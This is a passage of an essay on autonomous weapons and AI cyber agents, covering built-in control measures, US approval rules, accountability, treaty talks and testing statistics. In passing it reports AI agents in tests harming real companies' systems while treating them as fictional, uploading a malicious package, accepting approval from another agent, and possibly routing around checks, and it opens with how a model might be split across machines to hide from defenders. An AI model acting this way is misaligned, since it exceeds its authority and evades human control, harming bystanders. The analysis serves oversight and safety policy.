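They also suggest dividing a model among many machines. If it needs 20 machines and each is available 95% of the time, all 20 will be available at once only 36% of the time. Keeping each part on two machines raises this to 95% if failures are independent, but doubles the number of machines that defenders might find. The parts also have to keep exchanging data, which slows the model. If each word fragment takes a second to generate, a plan of 5,000 fragments takes 83 minutes. That would be too slow for a fast-moving fight, but perhaps not for a weapon that hides in a power company's network for months.

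Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle by arguing that networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because messages between computers follow precise rules. Those rules help software recognise what kind of computer it has found, but not whether a hospital depends on it or whether its owner is the intended enemy. Claude communicated with real companies' systems without difficulty while treating them as fictional. Such mistakes might make a weapon less effective, but they could also make it more dangerous to bystanders.

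Defence may be better than the argument assumes, but it is uneven. When one Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a software registry, the registry automatically removed it within about an hour, but the package had already run on 15 real systems. Microsoft had released a fix six months before the Slammer worm appeared, but at least 75,000 computers still lacked it. AI that finds flaws faster will help defenders only if people install the fixes.

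Even a persistent weapon would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. Dubber and Lazar sensibly recommend keeping manual controls and separating networks so that an intruder in one cannot easily enter another. Their case is strongest for infrastructure that can no longer run without computers. They make it plausible that a military could release an agent that takes months to remove, but don't establish how likely such an agent is to cause deaths on a large scale.

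### What militaries are known to have

Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent of this kind. That is weak evidence that none exists, because governments keep these programmes secret and a weapon loses much of its value once the enemy knows which flaw it uses.

The known work is mostly defensive. Besides the American programmes described earlier, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported in 2012 that Japan's defence ministry had been developing a virus to track down and disable other viruses. A NATO research group has published a design, which assumes that enemy malware will get in, for software agents that would defend military networks largely on their own.

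An autonomous agent is safer defending a military's own network than pursuing an attacker through other people's, because the military has authority over its own computers and can usually reach them to correct a mistake. But an agent that mistook a software update for an attack could still disconnect an army's radios during a battle.

A self-spreading program can cause harm even when its author means it to help. In August 2003 an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network.

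The American directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber weapons. Vignard reports that people familiar with its drafting called this a practical decision, because addressing cyber issues would have delayed an urgently needed policy on robots.

### Building limits into a cyber weapon

Raymond, Conti and colleagues at West Point, US Cyber Command and a security company expected militaries to use more malicious software. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, their paper, proposes measures to control the software's damage and spread. There are four main kinds of limit, and each addresses a different failure.

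Target checks reduce the harm when a weapon reaches the wrong computer. They should establish where the computer is, what it does and whose it is, and the weapon should do nothing if any answer is missing. Stuxnet's checks were very good on what the equipment did but tested little else. A single clue can mislead, as in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, where the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. An army and a hospital may also rent space on the same server, so even correctly identifying the machine may not be enough.

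Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, and Welchia to remove itself at the start of 2004. A date set days ahead would stop forgotten copies from causing trouble years later, but it would not protect against a worm that infects nearly every vulnerable computer in ten minutes. An expiry date also depends on the infected computer's clock, which may be wrong.

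Limits on spread need to cover the total number of copies, not just the number each copy can make. A copy of Stuxnet on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. But if every copy can make three more, the tenth generation alone can contain 59,049. A better rule also limits the number of generations. If each copy can make three more and there are at most four generations after the original, the total cannot exceed 121. A fault in the counter could still defeat the limit, much as a flaw defeated the Morris worm's check for existing copies.

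Under staged authority, a person has to approve each major step, such as entering a network, spreading within it and damaging equipment. The weapon should stop if it receives no response. WannaCry did the reverse, continuing unless it received a response from a particular web address. A British researcher happened to register that address and stopped most of the spread, but copies that couldn't reach it kept spreading.

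The software must also be unable to approve its own next step or accept approval from another agent, as happened with the "GO" message in OpenAI's tests. Digital signatures can show who sent an order, but the signature check should run outside the part of the software that makes plans. Otherwise an agent may try to get around the check as it would any other obstacle.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This procedure could have helped with agents that took days to break into Hugging Face, but it would be far too slow for a worm like Slammer, so a fast-spreading weapon needs to stop automatically.

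An enemy can also attack any channel used to give permission. In 2011 American authorities, acting under a court order, took over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and sent the malware a command to shut down. An enemy who gained the same access to a military's servers could try to stop its weapons or, if commands lacked strong cryptographic signatures, redirect them. The channel may also reveal who is behind an attack, and it may not work inside a network with no internet connection.

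Requiring a weapon to stop whenever it loses contact with its operators is easier to accept for software than for a drone. A drone that abandons its mission may crash on someone or fall into enemy hands, whereas software that does nothing leaves the computer running. But stopping ends the attack, and the enemy may find the code, so a military that thinks it has only one chance will be tempted to let the weapon continue.

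## Who may approve and release an autonomous weapon

An expiry date or an approval step works as a safeguard only if someone with authority requires it before the weapon enters service. For most American weapons, that authority comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original version in 2012, and the Pentagon replaced it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the new version grew from 15 pages to 24 but added no major limits on what the military may develop. It mainly replaced a vague review process with a clear procedure, including a flow chart and an advisory working group of officials.

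### Which weapons need senior approval

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it before it is fielded, or made available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the approval before fielding.

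Many weapons don't need these approvals. The table shows how the directive would probably apply to weapons like those described so far, if the United States proposed them today.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile fired at a chosen radar | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode | No | People supervise it, and it intercepts sudden or massed attacks |
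| Armed drone that fires at drones attacking it while an operator watches | No | It is a supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Harpy, or a fully autonomous radar-hunting drone | Yes | It selects its own targets and no exemption applies |
| CAPTOR mine | No | The directive excludes mines |
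| Stuxnet, or an AI agent that attacks networks | No | The directive excludes cyber weapons |

The first four still have to pass the directive's testing requirements and a legal review. The last two fall outside it completely.

A supervised weapon that protects a base or a crewed vehicle is exempt from senior review only if it defends against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles, which covers drones that defend themselves, lacks this condition. The drones in the hypothetical strait, which fired 31 missiles in 80 seconds, might therefore be exempt if their designers had given operators a way to stop them before they did unacceptable damage. Senior reviewers ought to ask whether anyone could stop them in that time.

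Weapons also change after approval. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This rule works well for a missile that gets a new seeker every ten years. But if developers retrain a drone's recognition software every two weeks, the drone could change a great deal over a year without any single update looking substantial.

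The military service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who makes that decision. It also cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review set out in the 2012 directive. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the process has stopped dangerous weapons or has hardly ever been used.

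### Taking a radar-hunting drone through review

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches 60 square miles for enemy radars and attacks them without asking anyone. Before development, the three officials would have to verify that its design lets people exercise appropriate judgement and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They would also check that the drone stops or asks an operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. They would need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy who tries to interfere.

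Much of this is a promise, and the Air Force would have to show results before fielding the drone. Testers would have to assess it under realistic conditions. Its controls would have to be easy for trained operators to understand, and lawyers would have to complete their review. The Air Force would need a way to monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. Tests would have to show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later.

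The last two requirements are sensible because they allow for problems that testing misses. But new software does not help with a drone that is already in the air and out of contact.

The directive calls for reducing the probability and consequences of failure to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it gives no maximum rate of wrong attacks. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

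In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need, put a time limit on waivers or require anyone to publish them. A waiver removes the only step at which officials outside the service that wants the weapon must all agree to it, though the testing and legal requirements elsewhere in the directive still apply.

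### The gap for cyber weapons

Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the original directive had also excluded cyber systems. He said other policies govern them and the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement.

Those policies may be strict, but many of the rules on offensive cyber operations are classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with the directive. The exclusion also leads to odd results. A drone that chooses which generators to bomb would need approval from three senior officials twice, but the directive would not require any such approval for an AI agent that chooses which generators to shut down through a network, even if the agent cut off power to more people.

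### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define the phrase. Work, the former deputy secretary of defence, points out in the CNAS paper that the policy does not require a person to be in the loop or on the loop. He thinks people can exercise enough judgement when they decide to launch, and that requiring someone to be able to stop every weapon at every step would be unrealistic and undesirable.

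On this reading, a Harpy could satisfy the rule. Its crew would need to understand how it behaves and what is in the search area, and to choose the area and time carefully, but nobody would have to look at the radar before the Harpy hit it. The Pentagon's statement that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions therefore goes further than the directive requires.

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013. Judgement and control differ partly in timing. A Harpy crew exercises judgement before launch but may have no control afterwards. But some supporters of human control accept that people can exercise part of it beforehand, by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may be used. On that view, the two phrases overlap a good deal, and the remaining disagreement is whether those limits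 are enough when nobody can intervene.

The directive has stricter rules about changing a weapon after approval. Commanders of the major US commands must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would need senior approval, unless the officials have given it. The 2023 text drops the 2012 rule against drones selecting new targets after losing contact, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. If a brigade changes a setting so that its jammed drones keep hunting for tanks of a certain model, the drones become autonomous weapons, because a type of tank is not a "specific target group" under the directive. The brigade would then need approval from Washington or a waiver, even though one person might be able to make the change in a minute.

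### Where the rules stood in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and keep accountability clear. No new version seems to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon might have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. Unless it has, the 2023 directive still applies.

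Yearly review is more frequent than some critics asked for. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) called the directive insufficient for recent AI and recommended revising it every two to three years. Frequent revision keeps rules up to date, but it gives each administration more chances to loosen them.

Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added provisions on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would write the existing review process into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*,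 report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The committee would also:

- require weapons to allow human supervision, a way to intervene and a fallback to manual control
- have the military record why a weapon selected each target
- create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets

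Read strictly, the first proposal would rule out a weapon like the Harpy whenever its operators could not recall it. The committee probably did not intend that, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. Lawyers would have to settle whether a time limit set before launch counts as a way to intervene. The database seems the most useful proposal, because without it the Pentagon could study each failure separately and miss a fault that several weapons share. The Pentagon's testing office, which would check much of this, faces a large proposed budget cut.

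These provisions had not become law as of the latest reports. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes continuing House and Senate talks on a final text, and Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. It is unclear whether the autonomous weapons sections have survived. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce them. That could be easier because Democrats won both chambers in November. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee, and the committee's provisions largely follow a bill that he and Senator Chris Coons introduced.

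The Pentagon has reorganised the people who buy drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, with "direct reporting" in the post's title. The new post does not by itself change who approves autonomous weapons, because the directive names the approving officials.

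Another memorandum puts pressure on officials who approve weapons for use against drones. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, they must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must document why. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once lawyers have the necessary information. Reusing old test results for an identical weapon is a reasonable way to save time. But if approvals don't need the same justification as refusals, an official who is unsure has a reason to approve.

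The largest planned change is a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Led by a four-star officer, it would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the military. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Reuters, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October. Congress must authorize a full combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

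The officials setting up the command want to choose which systems the military buys in large numbers based on competitions, exercises and "combat performance", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Under the directive, combat counts as fielding but exercises and experiments don't, so a new autonomous weapon would still need senior approval, an exemption or a waiver before its first battle. If the command is judged by how quickly it supplies drones, it will probably ask for waivers often, so it matters that someone outside the command decides whether to grant them.

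### From the policy to the person who launches

Approval in Washington permits a military to have a weapon, but someone in the field still has to decide to use it. Work proposed seven principles in 2021 for how responsibility should pass down to that person. They are his suggestions and not official policy, though they follow the directive closely:

1. A responsible chain of human command guides every use and sets the objectives and limits.
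2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, including by activating an autonomous weapon.
3. Responsibility for using force can never pass to a machine.
4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon needs enough information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within the limits they set.
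6. A deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough human judgement, so supervision during the attack is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and someone must investigate every unintended attack on civilians.

Suppose a colonel sends the radar-hunting drone over its 60 square miles for two hours, and it destroys a weather radar at an airport, killing three technicians. If the colonel ignored a warning that the drone confuses weather radars with its targets, the fault is mainly hers. If testers knew about the problem and left it out of the manual, the fault is mainly theirs. The officials who approved the drone share the blame if they saw the test results and asked no questions about them.

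She might also have known the odds. If the drone mistakes 2% of weather radars for enemy radars and there are five weather radars in the area, it has a nearly 10% chance of attacking at least one of them. Work writes that when a weapon's behaviour is significantly uncertain, people must take responsibility for the uncertainty and the range of possible results. The colonel would then have to explain why destroying the enemy's radars justified that risk to people near the weather radars, and why she didn't exclude the airport from the search area.

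Annett and Giordano would stop the drone earlier. They also want responsibility to persist at every level, but they think choosing and attacking a target should require immediate human evaluation and approval. They accept that this causes delay. Under their model, the colonel would have a chance to see the airport, but only if the drone had a working link.

### Answering for what nobody foresaw

The hardest case is when no tester, official or commander knew the drone could make this mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible when a sufficiently autonomous weapon does wrong. Its programmers didn't choose the target, its commander couldn't predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

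Legal responsibility is similarly hard to assign. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which the colonel lacked. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine is hard to apply to a drone, because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

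But a commander can be held accountable without being guilty of a crime. She can be required to explain her decisions, and she can lose her command for taking too great a risk. She can also foresee that a system may fail without knowing how. Before the F-22s crossed the date line, nobody had predicted that their navigation would fail there, but any pilot could have predicted that new software would have some faults. The colonel could not foresee the attack on the weather radar, but she knew that the drone might go wrong somehow, and she chose how many drones to send, for how long and over which people. She can fairly be held accountable for those choices because they determine how much harm an unknown fault can do.

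She can't fairly answer for more than that if the people above her gave her false confidence. Work's fourth principle requires her to have sufficient information about how the weapon will perform. Read strictly, it would forbid her to use a weapon whose behaviour in that area nobody understands. A looser reading would let her rely on a certificate, and responsibility should then move up to whoever signed it. But six senior officials sign, so each can easily blame another. The directive gives them duties but sets no penalty for approving a weapon carelessly.

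Governments can pay compensation for harm even when no individual deserves punishment. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Compensation doesn't satisfy people who want someone held to account, but it gives a government a reason to care about faults that no court could blame on a commander.

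Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, as when a well-maintained aircraft crashes because of a hidden defect. This is a weak objection to autonomous weapons if such cases are rare, but a strong one if militaries field weapons so poorly understood that investigators usually conclude nobody could have foreseen the failure.

### Who should set the limits

People who disagree about autonomous weapons often disagree about who should be able to forbid them.

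| Party | What it wants | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose, with its own review of weapons | It can change or waive its own rules |
| Anthropic | A contract that keeps its AI out of fully autonomous weapons | A private company would be limiting an elected government |
| Human Rights Watch | A binding treaty that ensures meaningful human control | The strongest militaries may not join |
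| International Committee of the Red Cross | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest | Governments would have to agree how predictable is predictable enough |
| States in favour of a treaty | New binding rules, though they differ on how much to ban | They include few of the leading developers |
| States against a treaty | Existing law and national policies | Existing law has no specific limits on search time or area |

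The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed openly in 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its AI for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The company lost a $200 million contract, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

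The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position wider policy. As the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains, it orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The government has a good argument that voters, through their representatives, should decide how the country fights. Commanders also can't rely on software if its supplier might forbid its use halfway through a war. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea, and a developer may know better than its customer where its product fails. The directive is also a weaker safeguard than a contract in one respect, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Legislation would address both concerns, since elected representatives would write it and the Pentagon could not change it alone.

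Military opinion also varies. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining what to hit. He said people would first need to be confident that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press.

Human Rights Watch called the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security risks. In a review with Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, it also warned that the directive could help the development of these weapons. It probably could, since a clear route to approval gives developers more confidence to invest. But weapons developed under a clear procedure may also be safer than ones that commanders improvise in wartime.

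### Britain and China

Britain's policy is close to the American one. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so the phrase is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined, so it is hard to say which British weapons the policy would rule out.

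China supports a ban in principle but defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed their five basic characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, China accepted other autonomous weapons if people can suspend them at any time.

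A Harpy doesn't meet China's description of a banned weapon, because it neither attacks indiscriminately nor learns. A weapon that did meet all five conditions would already be illegal, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. The 2022 condition is more demanding, and taken literally it is stricter than the American directive, which lets a weapon continue when nobody can reach it. But China has not published a review procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09, so it is hard to know whether its armed forces apply the condition.

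### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. More than 120 states, including Austria, Costa Rica and Pakistan, have supported a binding treaty. A Harvard Law School clinic listed ten states that, as of 2023, had consistently resisted negotiating one: the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. All ten were investing heavily in military AI.

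The two-year mandate from the 2026 talks is a compromise. It is progress because experts are to develop an instrument rather than just discuss one, but the instrument need not be binding. The convention also works by consensus, so any member can block the result.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that major powers eventually abide by norms that other states create in this way. The evidence is mixed. The landmine treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure. It would also be harder to enforce, because an inspector can recognise a landmine,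 but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for approval.

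## What trial deployments can and cannot prove

Officials who approve autonomous weapons can't tell how one will behave by looking at it, so they depend on test and evaluation, the formal process of checking that a weapon works as required before it is fielded. American law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon suits typical military users. Testing is expensive. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons.

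In a trial deployment, real units use a small number of the weapons under realistic or operational conditions, mainly to learn how the weapons behave.

### What laboratory tests miss

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that has long analysed weapon tests for the Pentagon, explains that traditional testing works for systems such as anti-lock brakes because they have few possible states. A drone can have far more. If its behaviour depends on ten things, such as the weather, the light and the type of vehicle below, and each can take four values, there are about a million combinations, and a team testing 100 a day would need nearly 29 years to get through them. Testers can skip most combinations if they know which factors matter, but developers often don't know which features of an image their recognition software relies on, so they can't safely skip many.

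Laboratory software may also differ from the software on the drone. Steckler reports that the best object-detection programs small enough to run on a drone's own computer perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

Testers can't copy tactics that an enemy has kept secret or hasn't invented yet. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones fairly quickly, but limited early testing left the drones vulnerable to jamming in Ukraine. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, and it has good reason to save its best methods for a war.

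Operators behave differently in the field too. In a laboratory they are rested and know that someone is watching, and the manufacturer's engineers may be in the next room. In combat they might misuse a weapon or refuse to use it. Steckler describes a warship captain who delayed installing an AI-based software update during the US Navy's 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen because he was unsure about using the system in combat. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, traces many of these problems to procurement officials and contractors, whose choices during development made operators likely to fail. A test can expose a confusing display only if the people using it are as tired and hurried as a crew in combat.

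### Simulations, ranges, exercises and operations

Militaries can test a weapon in four main settings, which differ in what they can reveal.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds to thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | Anything the designers of the simulation left out |
| Range test | How real sensors, radios and warheads perform | Surprises, because the range is empty of civilians and the team has planned each run |
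| Exercise | How ordinary units use the weapon, with muddled orders and opponents who react | The real enemy's equipment and tactics, and the stress of actual danger |
| Limited operational use | How the weapon performs against the real enemy, in the real terrain | Rare situations, and many of its own mistakes if nobody can inspect what it hit |

The settings work best when people use each one to check the one before. If a simulation predicts that a drone will recognise 95% of enemy vehicles but it recognises only 70% on the range, the developers should correct the simulation before running it again. CNAS (2025) similarly recommends revising the measures used in testing as a system develops, because good technical scores may not translate into good performance in operations.

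Simulation alone isn't enough to test these weapons. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that the key to finding hidden coding errors is testing, mostly in the real world. Carmakers have a big advantage over weapon designers here, because they can collect data on the same roads their customers will use, while no military has comparable data on a war that hasn't started. Even so, according to Steckler, Waymo still needs remote staff to help its cars through difficult situations, although its latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where they operate.

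A military can get some of the benefit of operational use without most of the danger by running a silent trial, in which a drone flies over the real battlefield with its weapons locked and records what it would have attacked. People then compare its choices with what was there. This is probably the best way to find recognition errors, but it can't show how an enemy would react to the attacks or whether operators would approve bad ones.

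### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of choosing a wrong target each time it encounters something, and that the encounters are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers see no mistakes, they can ask how large *p* could be before such a good record would be very lucky, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The calculation takes three steps:

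1. Set the chance of a clean record equal to 5%: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Dividing three by the number of encounters a weapon completes without a failure gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. After 30 such encounters, the weapon could still fail one time in ten. After 300, the bound falls to one in 100. Showing that the weapon fails less than once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a million, roughly that of the Patriot batteries in Iraq, would take about three million.

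The true rate may be far below the bound, but a weapon has to be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass. If its true rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it needs a rate of about one in 285,000. If the testers accept one mistake, they need about 47,000 encounters to reach the same bound.

Switchblades cost roughly $100,000 each, so a test that destroyed 30,000 of them would cost $3 billion. Testers can avoid most of this cost by flying the seeker on a reusable aircraft, which can encounter many vehicles in one flight. A large war also produces encounters quickly. By Steckler's figures, Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, or 30,000 in less than four days. But human pilots choose the targets for most of those drones, and a drone that explodes can't be checked afterwards.

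Both shortcuts also make it less plausible that encounters are independent. If a drone makes 150 flights and passes 200 vehicles on each, it has 30,000 encounters. But the vehicles it passes on one flight share the same road, light and weather, so a fault that affects one encounter may affect them all. In the extreme case, the testers have only 150 independent trials, and the bound is one in 50.

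The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test. Suppose all 30,000 trials took place in clear air, but 1% of encounters in a real war happen in thick smoke. The drone could choose wrongly every time there is smoke and still have a perfect test record. Its failure rate in the war would then be at least 1%, which is 100 times the bound.

Testers can improve on random sampling by targeting suspected weaknesses. Someone who suspects that smoke interferes with the drone can fly it through smoke 50 times and probably find out within a day. These tests find faults that can be fixed, but they don't give a failure rate for the whole war. Commanders can also demand less proof if a mistake would do less damage. A weapon that carries one missile and searches an empty stretch of sea for half an hour doesn't need as strong a record as one that patrols over a city.

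### When the software or the enemy changes

Thirty thousand clean encounters are evidence about one version of the software. If developers retrain the recognition program every two weeks, testers would need more than 2,000 encounters a day to reach that number before the next version arrives.

Some of the old evidence may still hold, since a correction to the map display is unlikely to change how a drone recognises tanks. But retraining can alter any of a program's answers, including ones that used to be right. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem often creates others. When developers trained autonomous vehicles on data from crashes, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often. Older weapons can have similar trouble. THAAD, an American missile defence system that the Army first fielded in 2008, failed tests after software upgrades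 as recently as 2020.

Testers can replay recordings of old encounters through each new version, which is cheap and catches many errors of this kind. They have to keep some recordings away from the developers, because a program trained on the test recordings may learn those particular answers and do no better on anything else. Replays also can't show how an enemy would respond if the new version acted differently.

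An adapting enemy is harder to test for because the enemy chooses what the weapon encounters. If one paint pattern in 10,000 makes a drone mistake a bus for a missile launcher, the drone may do well in random tests. But an enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every bus in a city, raising the failure rate from 0.01% to nearly 100% without any change to the drone. The 3/*n* rule applies to accidental failures and is of very little use against someone who is searching for a mistake.

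### Designing a trial worth running

Trials can answer some questions much better than others. If a squadron spent two months trying out six of the hypothetical radar-hunting drones that the Air Force wants to send over 60 square miles, the drones wouldn't have enough encounters to prove that mistakes are extremely rare. But the trial could show whether the squadron understands the drone and can stop it, which are the two things a commander needs.

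Before each flight, the crew should write down what they expect the drone to do and what would make it fail. If they make 50 predictions and ten are wrong, those ten are the most useful result of the trial. Without a written record, people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected whatever happened. The officers who will use the drone should make the predictions, because its engineers won't be there in a war.

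The drone should log what its sensors detected, how the software classified each object, which messages arrived and when, and what the operators did. The logs also have to include everything the drone ignored, because otherwise nobody can count the encounters, and *n* in the formula is a guess. They should include near misses too, such as a weather radar that the software almost classified as a target.

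The squadron should jam its own drones without warning, including during an attack, and check that each one follows its lost-link instructions. It should also practise stopping them. If all the drones stop in time in 60 independent drills, the 3/*n* rule shows that fewer than about 5% of stop orders fail under those conditions. Sixty drills in two months is realistic. The squadron should record the slowest response as well as the average, because one drone that takes nine minutes to stop can do more damage than five that take 20 seconds each.

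An opposing team should try to deceive the drones, and it should not work for the manufacturer or for the officers who want to buy them. Steckler recommends hiring staff to fool sensors and poison training data as an enemy might. If the team finds a reliable trick in a week, a serious enemy will probably find it too. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because an enemy may have years to look and a captured drone to practise on.

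Finally, everyone should agree beforehand on what each result will lead to. For the radar-hunting drone, the rules might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| 3,000 encounters in a silent trial with no wrong choices, and 60 clean stop drills | Allow attacks, with a person approving each one |
| A wrong choice that engineers can explain and correct | Correct it and start counting again |
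| A wrong choice that nobody can explain, or a drone that ignores an order to stop | Ground every copy until someone finds the cause |
| The opposing team fools the drone repeatedly after two corrections | End the trial and consider another design |

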